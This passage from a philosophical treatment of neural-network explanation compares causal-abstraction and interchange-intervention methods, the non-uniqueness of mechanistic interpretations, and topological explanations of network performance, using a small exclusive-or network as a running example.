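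To test the match, a researcher first groups the network's units into the variables of the algorithm, which is a vertical claim about the network's parts. Part of this step may only change the description, as when h2 is relabelled "AND", and that part concerns implementation rather than parthood. The interventions then test the horizontal claim that these parts affect one another as the algorithm's variables do.

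### The condition

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this idea to define what it takes for a system to implement a computation. They treat both the system and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from the values of others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule, most simply with a fixed value.

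Let L be the low-level model, here the network, and let H be the high-level model, the algorithm. Run(L_i) is the complete set of values that L takes after an intervention i. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The condition is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same state.

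*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement does not by itself determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Researchers therefore often look for a constructive abstraction, in which each variable has its own group of units, no two groups overlap, and a variable's value depends only on the units in its group. Some units may belong to no group.

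Most tests use interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but gives some units the values they have on another input, the source. The researcher does the same with the matching variable in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which they agree. For a variable A that corresponds to a group of units V, it is

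IIA(A) = (1/n²) × Σ [output of the network on b with V from s = output of the algorithm on b with A from s]

where n is the number of possible inputs and the sum covers every pair of a base b and a source s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Large networks have too many possible inputs for researchers to check every pair, so they use a sample.

### Two algorithms for one network

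The gate algorithm has two variables, OR and AND, and outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. To match it to the exclusive-or network, we map h1 to OR and h2 to AND. The counting algorithm has one variable, Count, and outputs 1 if Count is 1. To match it to the same network, we map the pair (h1, h2) to Count, so that (0,0) means 0, (1,0) means 1 and (1,1) means 2.

The table shows one test of each algorithm, with (1,1) as the base and (0,1) as the source.

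| | Gate algorithm | Counting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Variable taken from the source | AND | Count |
| Change in that variable | from 1 to 0 | from 2 to 1 |
| Units patched | h2 | h1 and h2 |
| Hidden units afterwards | h1 = 1, h2 = 0 | h1 = 1, h2 = 0 |
| Output of the network | 1 | 1 |
| Output of the algorithm | 1 | 1 |

Four inputs give 16 pairs, and the network agrees with the relevant algorithm on all 16 for each of OR, AND and Count. The IIA is therefore 1 for both algorithms, so the same network supports two divisions into parts. The gate algorithm divides the hidden layer into two components that work in parallel, while the counting algorithm treats the layer as one component in a chain.

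The counting algorithm passes an easier test, though. Patching both hidden units replaces everything that y receives, so the network must produce the output it gives for the source input. Any algorithm with a single intermediate variable will also pass if the hidden layer encodes that variable and the variable determines the output. Even an algorithm whose only variable is the final answer would score 1.

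The gate algorithm could have failed this test, as a similar algorithm does. A variant that outputs 1 whenever OR and AND differ also gives the right answer for all four inputs, because OR is never 0 when AND is 1. But if we take h1 from (0,0) and put it into a run on (1,1), then h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. The variant predicts an output of 1, while the network outputs 0 because h1 − h2 is −1. They disagree on only this one of the 16 pairs, so the variant's IIA for OR is 15/16, or about 0.94. The original gate algorithm correctly predicts 0 for this pair and passes.

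No input produces the state h1 = 0, h2 = 1, and no state of the counting algorithm corresponds to it, because no number of ones makes AND true and OR false. Patching both units together never produces it either, so testing only the counting algorithm would not reveal what the network does in this state.

The two algorithms do not contradict each other. Count is the sum of OR and AND, so grouping the gate algorithm's two variables gives the counting algorithm. It is harder to say whether the grouped pair is a mechanism or a mere aggregate, as it was for the merged component X5. But the exclusive-or network has only two hidden units, and a larger network allows many more matches.

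### How many explanations fit a small network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a single explanation of a given behaviour. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. By their definition, two explanations are incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

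They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, which is small enough to search exhaustively. They then tried the two strategies that researchers use on large models:

- Circuit first: they deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether the rest still computed exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with its activations, and found 535.8 labellings per circuit on average.
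- Algorithm first: they took two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched for groups of units that matched their variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

In another network of the same size, four of 56 candidate formulas for exclusive-or had perfect mappings. The problem grew with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates. When they increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit labelling.

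Some of these explanations may differ only in harmless ways. For example, the enlarged exclusive-or network has two idle units, h3 and h4, and we can keep or delete each one without changing any output. This gives four perfect circuits, all with the same working parts.

The choice of labels can also matter less than it seems. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues describe in full, a unit receives signals from two others, which they label NAND (off only when both inputs are on) and NOR (on only when both are off). Without moving the dividing line between the unit's high and low activations, they can label it as either an OR gate or a copy of the NAND unit. The two labels disagree only if NAND is off while NOR is on, which no input can cause. A researcher could force that combination and see how the unit responds, just as patching h1 ruled out the variant of the gate algorithm. Moving the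 dividing line gives the unit another label without changing what it does.

This doesn't account for the 159 mappings, which had already passed intervention tests. Some of them may be equally harmless, since researchers can patch a value in any layer it passes through. But the mappings belong to two different algorithms, and the IIA gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. A language model has to do far more with its units, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations. But when they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Those layers had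 at most three units each, and the search did not cover the larger layers before them.

### When the map can be anything

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of units, but trained networks often represent a feature as a direction across many units. Geiger and colleagues describe an example from earlier work by Geiger and others, which used a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and should answer yes only if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers found no groups of units in the trained network that matched the algorithm's variables. But they did find the algorithm when they rotated the axes along which they measured a layer's activations, so that each new axis could combine many units.

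A method called distributed alignment search found the rotation. It starts with an initial rotation, swaps values along the new axes between base and source, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts the rotation to make the two agree more often, much as training adjusts a network's weights, but it leaves the network itself unchanged.

A rotation is a simple kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible map within each layer, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, as long as researchers test it only with interchange interventions and a few further assumptions hold:

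- One could list all the possible inputs, as with texts.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm's variable. Since no layer loses information, the map can identify the input from the activations, calculate the variable's value for that input, and store it on a new axis. When a researcher then swaps the value on this axis, the result usually matches no real input, so the map can translate it back into whichever activations make the rest of the network produce the output that the algorithm predicts.

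This proof does not apply to the exclusive-or network, because that network loses information. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so no map can recover x1 from the hidden layer, and an algorithm that keeps x1 as its intermediate variable cannot match the network. Networks with continuous activations usually retain some trace of such differences, which a complicated map can use even if it is too faint to affect the network's output.

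Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer can find such maps in practice. On hierarchical equality, a small network matched the algorithm much less well in its third layer than in earlier layers when the maps were linear. With non-linear maps, it matched almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network compares the pairs would therefore depend on the type of map. Non-linear maps also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

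They obtained similar results with Pythia, a family of language models, on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm checks whether the names in a sentence follow the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the answer accordingly. Non-linear maps matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also matched it, less accurately, to fully trained versions of the smallest models, which never learn the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network performs the task.

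Some matches were hard to find. For hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and then works out the answer in one step. The IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map, roughly what guessing would give. The information seemed to be present, so they suspect their maps were not powerful enough.

Philosophers had a similar dispute earlier. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts whose causal relations match those in the computation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this reply is incomplete, because a researcher with enough freedom in choosing the parts can make their causal relations match too.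 The interventions therefore test a network's horizontal organisation only if there are limits on how the researcher may define its parts.

### Allowing only linear maps

Researchers usually restrict the maps to linear ones, such as rotations. This is reasonable because units begin by adding up weighted activations, so a later layer can easily use information that is available in linear form. The results for Pythia also support the restriction. With linear maps, the IIA for the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy during training, and came close to perfect only at the end. Recent work still relies on linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, studies how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, and looks for each variable in a small linear subspace of the activations.

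Linear maps can miss variables that a network represents non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that had learned to repeat a list of symbols. These networks used a vector's direction for a symbol's identity and its size for the symbol's position in the list. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so a linear map cannot separate them. But Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable non-linearly, so considering only linear maps may matter little in practice.

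Linear maps can also pick out features that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows this with a direction halfway between an inert unit and a direction that affects the output. Suppose unit a turns on the output if it exceeds 0.5, and unit b affects nothing. On the base input, both are 0. On the source input, a is 0 and b is 2. We rotate the axes by 45 degrees and rescale them to get p = (a + b)/2 and q = (b − a)/2. If we take p from the source, where it is 1, and keep q from the base, where it is 0, then a = p − q = 1. The output turns on, so b seems to control it, although a was 0 in both runs. Blocking b would expose the error, because the output would not change. This is a reason to combine alignment maps with the ordinary tests for components.

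*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) limits linear maps further by using only those that cannot lengthen any vector, so they cannot magnify a faint trace into a usable signal. It also notes that more than one map can align the same two causal models. Such limits cannot guarantee a unique mapping in general, because Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings without using any rotations.

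### New inputs

A map that has merely memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task by training a map on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with entirely different names. The IIA was low, although their maps did generalise to unseen examples of the kind they were trained on.

Geiger and colleagues give generalisation a central role. Researchers who say that a system runs an algorithm usually want to predict what the system will do in cases they haven't examined. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that such predictions can work for language models from Huang and others, who located variables with linear maps and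 used them to predict how a model would perform when a task changed in some incidental way, such as a switch to Canadian dollars in a question about prices.

New inputs can also help us choose between algorithms. If the exclusive-or network receives the inputs 0.3 and 0.3, their sum is 0.6, so h1 comes on, h2 stays off and the output is 1. The counting algorithm predicts this if we take it to add the inputs and round the sum to the nearest whole number. The gate algorithm predicts 0 if we take it to round each input first, as a digital circuit would. This test therefore favours the counting algorithm, whereas only the gate algorithm could predict what happens when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. We could let the gates respond to the sum of the inputs instead, but the gate algorithm would then just restate the network's own rules.

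### Simplicity and other virtues

Another proposal is to prefer the simplest match. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would leave a single explanation, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. Simplicity also has several meanings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony (the number of entities an explanation posits), conciseness (the length of its description given some background theory) and complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). The counting algorithm is more parsimonious, because it has one intermediate variable instead of two. But if the background theory includes logic gates and no arithmetic, the gate algorithm is more concise, because a description of the counting algorithm would have to define the count in terms of gates.

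Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value precision, the extent to which an explanation concentrates its predictions on particular outcomes. The gate algorithm is more precise than the counting algorithm because only the gate algorithm makes a prediction about the state h1 = 0, h2 = 1. The virtues can therefore give conflicting reasons for choosing between the algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that an explanation should account for every state of the network. The counting algorithm can still meet this requirement if we decide that h1 = 0, h2 = 1 means a count of 0, because the network's output in that state is 0, as the algorithm predicts. Deciding that it means a count of 2 works just as well. The requirement therefore leaves us with two arbitrary maps instead of one natural one.

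Simplicity may be more useful as a standard for maps than for algorithms. Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear map with eight layers could match the 410-million-parameter Pythia model to an algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the model from the existence of some map, but the simplest map that works does reflect what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues warn that nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers never settled the same question for probes, the small models they train to read a feature from a network's activations.

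### Implementing an algorithm and explaining by it

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep a permissive definition of implementation, because a researcher could in principle use even a contrived map to control the network. They add that a network can implement an algorithm that is not a good explanation of what the network does.

Two circuits for hierarchical equality illustrate this. In the ordinary circuit, B1 compares the first pair, B2 compares the second pair, and C compares B1 with B2. In the other circuit, D1 compares the first pair, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and C copies D2. No component of this second circuit compares only the second pair, but we can recover that result from D1 and D2, because they have the same value exactly when the objects in the second pair match. With B2 redefined in this way, the second circuit implements the ordinary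 algorithm.

The difficulty appears when a researcher intervenes on the second circuit. To set B1 to 0, they have to fix D1 at 0 and also replace the rule for D2 so that it responds only to the second pair. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really run the ordinary algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think such intuitions are about good explanation, and especially about whether the algorithm would predict behaviour on new inputs. A mechanist can add a more direct reason. The algorithm describes two comparisons that run in parallel and feed a third, and the second circuit's components are not arranged that way.

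The algorithm that matches a network perfectly is not always the best explanation of it. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as the same and therefore gives a wrong answer. Only an algorithm that includes this exception matches the network exactly, but we need the ordinary algorithm, without it, to say that the network misrepresented the pair. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the ordinary algorithm may still explain more, perhaps because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it.

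Some researchers would give up the demand for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position on which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. Williams and colleagues think causal abstraction fits their pluralism, since it relates high-level and low-level descriptions that serve different goals. Accepting both explanations is plausible for the gate and counting algorithms, because one groups the variables of the other, but the gate algorithm and its variant imply different outputs for the same intervention, so at most one can be right. The hardest cases are explanations that agree about every intervention anyone can perform, though neither groups the other's variables. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental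 results.

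## Explanations from patterns of connection

A topological explanation accounts for what a system does by the pattern of connections among its elements. It treats the system as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between them. An algorithm leaves out most of a network's detail but still specifies a role for each of its variables. A topological explanation leaves out these roles too, so it describes horizontal organisation but includes very little about the components.

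Two common measures are degree and average path length. A node's degree is its number of edges. A graph's average path length is the average number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes. The exclusive-or network has five nodes if we count the inputs. Ignoring the direction of the edges, h1 and h2 have a degree of 3, while x1, x2 and y have a degree of 2. Six of the ten pairs of nodes are one edge apart and four are two edges apart, so the average path length is (6 × 1 + 4 × 2)/10 = 1.4.

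Swapping the outgoing weights of h1 and h2 makes the network always output 0 but leaves these measures unchanged. So they can't explain why one arrangement computes exclusive-or and the other doesn't. Topological explanations are better suited to facts that depend on the pattern of connection and hold for many different weights.

### Kostić's four conditions

In *Topological Explanations*, Kostić holds that a's being F topologically explains why b is G if and only if four conditions are met. Often a and b are the same system.

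- T1: F is a topological property, and a really is F.
- T2: G is an empirical property, and b really is G.
- T3: If a had been F′ instead of F, b would have been G′ instead of G.
- T4: That a is F answers the question of why b is G.

For example, an infection may spread quickly because the population is a small-world network. In such a network, people's contacts tend to know one another, but a few long-range links keep the average path between people short. T3 holds because the infection would have spread more slowly in a regular network, where people have contact only with their neighbours.

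In T4's horizontal mode, the topological and empirical properties are at the same level, and in its vertical mode they are at different levels. Kostić illustrates the levels with degree, which is a local property of one node, and average path length, which is a global property of the whole network. He also describes a model of how an offshore wind farm affects marine life. In the model, carbon flows between groups of organisms, and some of it circulates in closed loops, which ecologists call recycling. The turbines give mussels a new habitat. The explanation is horizontal if we ask how this changes recycling at the mussels' own node, and vertical if we ask how it changes recycling in the whole network.

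An earlier version of the theory, *General theory of topological explanations and explanatory asymmetry* (Kostić 2020), draws the distinction differently. A vertical explanation uses a global topological property to explain a general property of the system, while a horizontal one uses local properties to explain local properties. Kostić's example is the brain's ability to move from one state to another. The vertical explanation is that the brain can control these transitions at all because it is a small-world network. The horizontal explanation is that the energy a particular transition takes depends on how well brain regions are linked through indirect routes.

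The two versions can classify the same explanation differently. Being a small-world network and being controllable are both properties of the whole brain, so the later wording seems to make the first explanation horizontal. Neither version of the vertical mode is vertical organisation, because neither requires dividing a whole into components.

### Why the explanation runs one way

A flagpole's height and the position of the sun explain the length of its shadow. We can also calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Many philosophers account for this asymmetry by saying that the flagpole causes the shadow. Kostić regards topological explanations as non-causal, so he needs another account. He offers three sources of asymmetry:

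- Property: the explaining property is topological, and the property it explains usually isn't. The reverse would then not be a topological explanation.
- Counterfactual: G may depend on F when F does not depend on G.
- Perspective: F may answer a question about G when G does not answer the corresponding question about F.

The modes belong to the third source because the question determines which mode applies. "Because it is a small-world network" answers the vertical question of why the brain is controllable, but "because it is controllable" doesn't answer why it is a small-world network. Likewise, in the horizontal mode, the energy a transition takes doesn't explain why the regions have the indirect links they have. Kostić adds that an explanation of how a system came to have its topology will probably be mechanistic.

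The first source is weak. We could define a "barometric" explanation as one that cites a barometer reading to explain something other than a reading. By definition, no such explanation could be reversed, but one that used the reading to explain a storm would still get the direction of explanation wrong. The account therefore has to depend more on the second source. Kostić acknowledges the philosopher Marc Lange's argument that counterfactual dependence alone cannot secure asymmetry, but defers a direct reply.

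### One hidden unit on a line

In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) applies Kostić's conditions to AI to complement the mechanistic strategy he defends elsewhere. His simplest case comes from work Chris Olah published in 2014, in which a network has to sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B runs from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1.

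Suppose there is one hidden unit, whose activation h(x) either never falls or never rises as x increases. The network puts x in class A if the score v·h(x) + c is greater than 0, where v and c are fixed numbers. If it correctly puts −0.8 and 0.8 in class B, both their scores are 0 or less. Since h never reverses direction, h(0) lies between h(−0.8) and h(0.8), or equals one of them. The score for 0 is then also 0 or less, so the network wrongly puts 0 in class B. A single unit can divide the line at only one point, and these classes need two. Adding layers of one unit each does not help, because composing such functions gives another that never reverses direction.

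Two hidden units are enough to separate the classes if one turns on when x > −1/2 and the other when x > 1/2. For inputs in class A, only the first is on. For inputs in class B, either both are on or neither is. This is the exclusive-or network again, with x in place of the sum x1 + x2. Smooth units can do the same if they rise steeply enough.

In Rabiza's analysis, F is having one hidden unit and G is failing to classify the data. For T3, he says that the network would classify the data accurately if it had two or more hidden units. This is too strong, because a network with two hidden units also fails if its weights are wrong. The proof shows only that success is impossible with one unit and possible with two. Kostić's account can accommodate this weaker result because it allows the explained fact to be a mathematical impossibility. T3 then requires only that success would have been possible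 if the network had been different.

The number of units is probably not a topological property in any interesting sense either. Every graph has some number of nodes, however they are connected, and the number needed here depends on the connections. If the input also goes directly to the output unit, one hidden unit is enough. For example, the hidden unit h can come on when x > −1/2, and the network can answer "A" when 5.5h − 3x − 4 > 0.

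| x | −1 | −2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | B | B | A | A | B | B |
| Score | −1 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The score changes linearly within each stretch, so its sign is correct throughout both classes. Rabiza says that no other pathway or architecture could give the same result in this minimal setting, but this is true only if the setting excludes direct connections, which many modern networks have.

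A better candidate for F is the dimension of the hidden layer's activation space. Dimension is a topological property in the mathematical sense, because stretching and bending a space don't change it. With one hidden unit and no direct connection from input to output, everything the output unit receives lies on a line, and stretching the line can't move a point out from between its neighbours.

Rabiza claims that, in general, a network needs at least n + 1 hidden units to classify n-dimensional data. He supports this with a two-dimensional case, in which class A is a disc of radius 1/3 and class B is a ring around it, between radii 2/3 and 1. Three threshold units can separate the classes by cutting the plane along the sides of an equilateral triangle. The triangle only just fits, because when its sides touch the disc, its corners touch the inner edge of the ring.

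A hidden layer of two units cannot separate the disc from the ring. If the layer stretches the plane without flattening it, the ring still surrounds the disc, so no straight line can separate them. If the layer flattens the plane, the centre of the disc lands on the same spot as some point of the ring, so both points get the same output.

By the same reasoning, n units in n dimensions are not enough whenever one class surrounds the other, but the rule doesn't hold for other data. If all of A lies to the left of all of B, one unit is enough on a line or in a plane. If the classes alternate along a line in the order B, A, B, A, B, the network needs four threshold units, one for each boundary, although the rule gives two. Rabiza limits the rule to "this kind of data representation". The limit matters because the number of units depends on how the classes are arranged as well as on the number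 of dimensions.

### Ten thousand random wirings

For larger networks, nobody can derive performance from the graph in this way, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In *Structural Analysis of Sparse Neural Networks*, Stier and Granitzer (2019) generated 10,000 random graphs with between 50 and 500 nodes. About half were small-world graphs, and the rest came from a method that gives a few nodes many edges. They directed the edges so that no path led back to its start, arranged the nodes in layers and added input and output units. They trained each network to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset.

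*Correlation Analysis between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks* (2021) also builds networks from small-world graphs, and notes that giving the edges directions removes some of a graph's properties. The resulting network may therefore lack some of the features that made the graph small-world.

Rabiza focuses on eccentricity, a node's distance from the node furthest away. In the exclusive-or network every node has an eccentricity of 2, so the variance is 0. Among the 10,000 networks, high variance tended to go with high accuracy. Rabiza thinks high variance may explain the accuracy, because short routes help training signals travel through a network, while long routes allow more steps of processing.

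The original study gives this proposal less support than he suggests. Stier and Granitzer caution that low variance alone does not explain good performance. They also used several statistical methods to predict accuracy from different sets of properties. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a method predicts, for two of these methods. The "four counts" are the numbers of nodes, edges, sources (nodes with no incoming edges) and sinks (nodes with no outgoing edges).

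| Properties used | Random forest | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.971 | 0.863 |
| Only the four counts | 0.966 | 0.652 |
| All except the four counts | 0.931 | 0.848 |
| Only variances, including that of eccentricity | 0.928 | 0.597 |

With the random forest, the most accurate method, the four counts predict almost as well as all the properties together. With linear regression, the other properties predict better than the counts. Either set predicts a good deal without the other, so the properties must vary together in these graphs, and the predictions alone can't show which matters.

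The number of sinks was the most influential single property, plausibly because a graph with few sinks creates a bottleneck. If the graph ends in a single node, the ten output units receive all their information about the image as one number. This explanation would also be based on the graph, but it differs from Rabiza's.

Stier and Granitzer generated the graphs at random before training, so the large differences in accuracy are good evidence that accuracy depends on the graph and is not just correlated with it. These differences do not show that accuracy depends on eccentricity. Testing that would require varying eccentricity while keeping the four counts fixed.

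*Deconstructing the Structure of Sparse Neural Networks* (2020) reports another test of wiring. The experimenters took wirings found by several algorithms that search for sparse networks that perform well, reset the weights at random and trained the networks again to classify small photographs. Wirings from two of the algorithms did better than random ones, especially when few connections remained, while those from a third did about as well as random ones. So some wirings help even without the weights that came with them, but the comparison doesn't identify the property responsible.

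### Loops, holes and friends

Other studies use a method called persistent homology to look for shapes in a network's weights or activations. Suppose four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and we join any two points that are no further apart than r. When r reaches 1, the four sides form a loop. When r reaches about 1.41, the diagonals join as well and fill the loop with triangles, so the loop persists from r = 1 to about r = 1.41. The longer a loop persists as r grows, the more likely it is to reflect a real feature of the data.

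Rabiza reports that Gabrielsson and Carlsson applied such methods to image recognisers in 2019. The first layer of these networks contains filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. The filters repeatedly formed a loop across different networks. Many of them detected edges at different angles, and rotating an edge detector through a full circle returns it to its starting position. Networks with a more persistent loop tended to do better on new images.

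They also trained otherwise identical networks on MNIST with the first layer fixed to an ideal loop of filters, fixed to random filters, or left to learn freely. They then tested the networks on photographs of house numbers. The networks with the ideal loop were substantially more accurate than the other two groups. Rabiza regards this as some of the clearest evidence from manipulation in the field, though he notes that nobody removed the loop from a network that had already learned it.

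Installing the ideal loop also gives the network good edge detectors for every angle, and these detectors, rather than the loop itself, could explain the benefit. One could test whether the loop itself helps by installing filters that form a loop but do not detect edges, or edge detectors that leave out a range of angles.

Corneanu and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate a network's accuracy on new data without test data. In Rabiza's account, they drew a graph whose nodes were units or filters and whose edges represented correlations between their activations, then measured how long its holes persisted. Longer persistence was associated with a smaller gap between performance on training data and on new data. Their predictions of test accuracy were off by 4.6 to 8.45 per cent. The method could be useful when labelled test data are scarce, but the evidence shows only a correlation, because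 they did not alter the holes to test whether accuracy would change.

Direct tests are easier when the graph is the input. A graph neural network passes information along the edges of the graph it receives. In one of Rabiza's examples, such a network predicts that a person will play basketball, and the tool GNNExplainer highlights a group of friends who like ball games. GNNExplainer only estimates which edges matter. A later tool, CF-GNNExplainer, searches for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes a prediction, then runs the network again to confirm the change, which shows that the prediction depends on those edges. However, the prediction would presumably be different if the same friends played chess, and their interests are not part of the pattern of connection.

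Rabiza is stricter about GSNAc, a program that classifies items by comparing their neighbourhoods in a graph. He calls the label's dependence on the graph trivial because the program's rule produces it and the mathematics of graphs doesn't require it. But T3 requires only that the label would have been different if the connections had been different, and Kostić denies that every topological explanation needs mathematical necessity. By Rabiza's standard the basketball case would fail too, since no theorem implies that people whose friends play basketball also play it.

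Rabiza doesn't classify any of these cases as horizontal or vertical, but he says that topological properties operate at the same level as what they explain, which suggests the horizontal mode. The classifications below are inferences from Kostić's definitions of the two modes.

| Topological property | What it should explain | 2020 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional hidden layer, as a limit on the whole network | Failure of the whole network | Vertical | Horizontal |
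| Variance of eccentricity in the whole network | Accuracy of the whole network | Vertical | Horizontal |
| Loop among the filters of the first layer | Accuracy of the whole network on new data | Neither | Vertical |
| Holes in the graph of correlated activations | Accuracy of the whole network on new data | Vertical | Horizontal |
| One person's group of friends | The prediction for that person | Horizontal | Horizontal |

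The loop fits neither mode in the 2020 version, because a property of one part is meant to explain a property of the whole. It comes closer to vertical organisation than the other cases do, since the first layer is a component of the network.

### Are these mechanistic explanations after all?

Several mechanists argue that topological explanations are either abstract descriptions of mechanisms or not explanations at all. Rabiza counts Craver, Mark Povich and Carlos Zednik among them. Levy and Bechtel, for example, treat patterns such as the feedforward loop as part of a mechanism's organisation.

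Kostić replies that if organisation can explain something while everything else about the mechanism stays fixed, the mechanist has conceded that topology explains by itself. But a mechanism's organisation includes more than a plain graph. For example, the two arrangements of the exclusive-or network have the same graph but differ in the signs of their connections. A mechanist can therefore hold that organisation explains something without conceding that topology alone does.

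Kostić and Kareem Khalifa also set conditions for a network model to count as a mechanistic explanation. Its nodes must represent a mechanism's entities and activities, and its edges must represent their interactions. The model must specify how this organisation is responsible for the phenomenon being explained, which must be at a higher level than the parts. *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms* (2023) argues that some but not all topological explanations are mechanistic.

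By these conditions, the case of one hidden unit is mechanistic as well as topological, because its nodes are units, its edges carry signals, and the failure belongs to the whole network. This is the only case with a mathematical proof of dependence, but it does not show that topology explains independently of mechanisms. An explanation from the wirings that Stier and Granitzer studied would also be both mechanistic and topological. The loop of filters is different, because two filters are neighbours in the loop when their weights are similar, whether or not they interact.

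Corneanu and colleagues' graph also fails the conditions, because its edges are correlations. Craver has objected to similar graphs in neuroscience, in which the nodes may be brain regions chosen because they are easy to measure, and the edges show only that activity in two regions rises and falls together. He argues that such a graph is evidence about how the brain works but doesn't explain anything, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm but doesn't explain it. In the enlarged exclusive-or network, for example, the unit h2 and the idle unit h3 always have the same value, so a graph of correlations would join them with the strongest possible edge, although neither affects the other and h3 affects nothing.

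Kostić grants that most models of this kind are only evidence, but argues that some are exceptions. He cites research suggesting that epileptic seizures become more likely as activity across the brain becomes more synchronised. If the risk of a seizure depends on synchrony while the anatomical connections stay the same, T3 holds, even though the model does not represent a mechanism. This reply is reasonable, but it requires evidence of dependence, which the work on holes in activation graphs does not yet provide.

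Craver and Povich also raise a problem about directionality. *The Directionality of Topological Explanations* (Kostić and Khalifa 2021) defines directionality as the requirement that if X explains Y, the absence of Y does not explain the absence of X. Asymmetry is the requirement that Y does not explain X. For example, having just one hidden unit explains why a network fails on the nested classes. By the same proof, a network that succeeds must have a different structure, but its success doesn't explain why it has that structure. Craver and Povich argue that topological explanations can rule out such reversals only if the explanations are backed by causation, constitution or a similar relation.

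Kostić and Khalifa answer that the three sources of asymmetry are enough. Success at classifying is not a topological property, so the reversal is not a topological explanation. When both properties are topological, Kostić and Khalifa rely on the counterfactual source. In the macaque brain, for example, some regions with no direct anatomical connection have correlated activity. One study found that the strength of these correlations depends on how often certain three-region patterns occur in the anatomical network, and Kostić and Khalifa argue that the reverse dependence does not hold. Finally, someone who asks why a network has two hidden units usually wants to know about its designer's decision. The designer may reply that one unit would have failed. This is a good explanation, but a causal one, because it works through the designer's knowledge and choice.

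The counterfactual part of the answer is harder to separate from causation than Kostić and Khalifa suggest. "If this network had succeeded, it would have had more than one hidden unit" sounds true when we reason backwards from the result. To reject it as a basis for explanation, we have to imagine changing the network's success without first changing its structure, which is impossible. An engineer can make success possible by adding a hidden unit, but can't add a hidden unit by making the network succeed. For neural networks, at least, this difference in what an intervention can do seems to be why we accept the explanation in only one direction.
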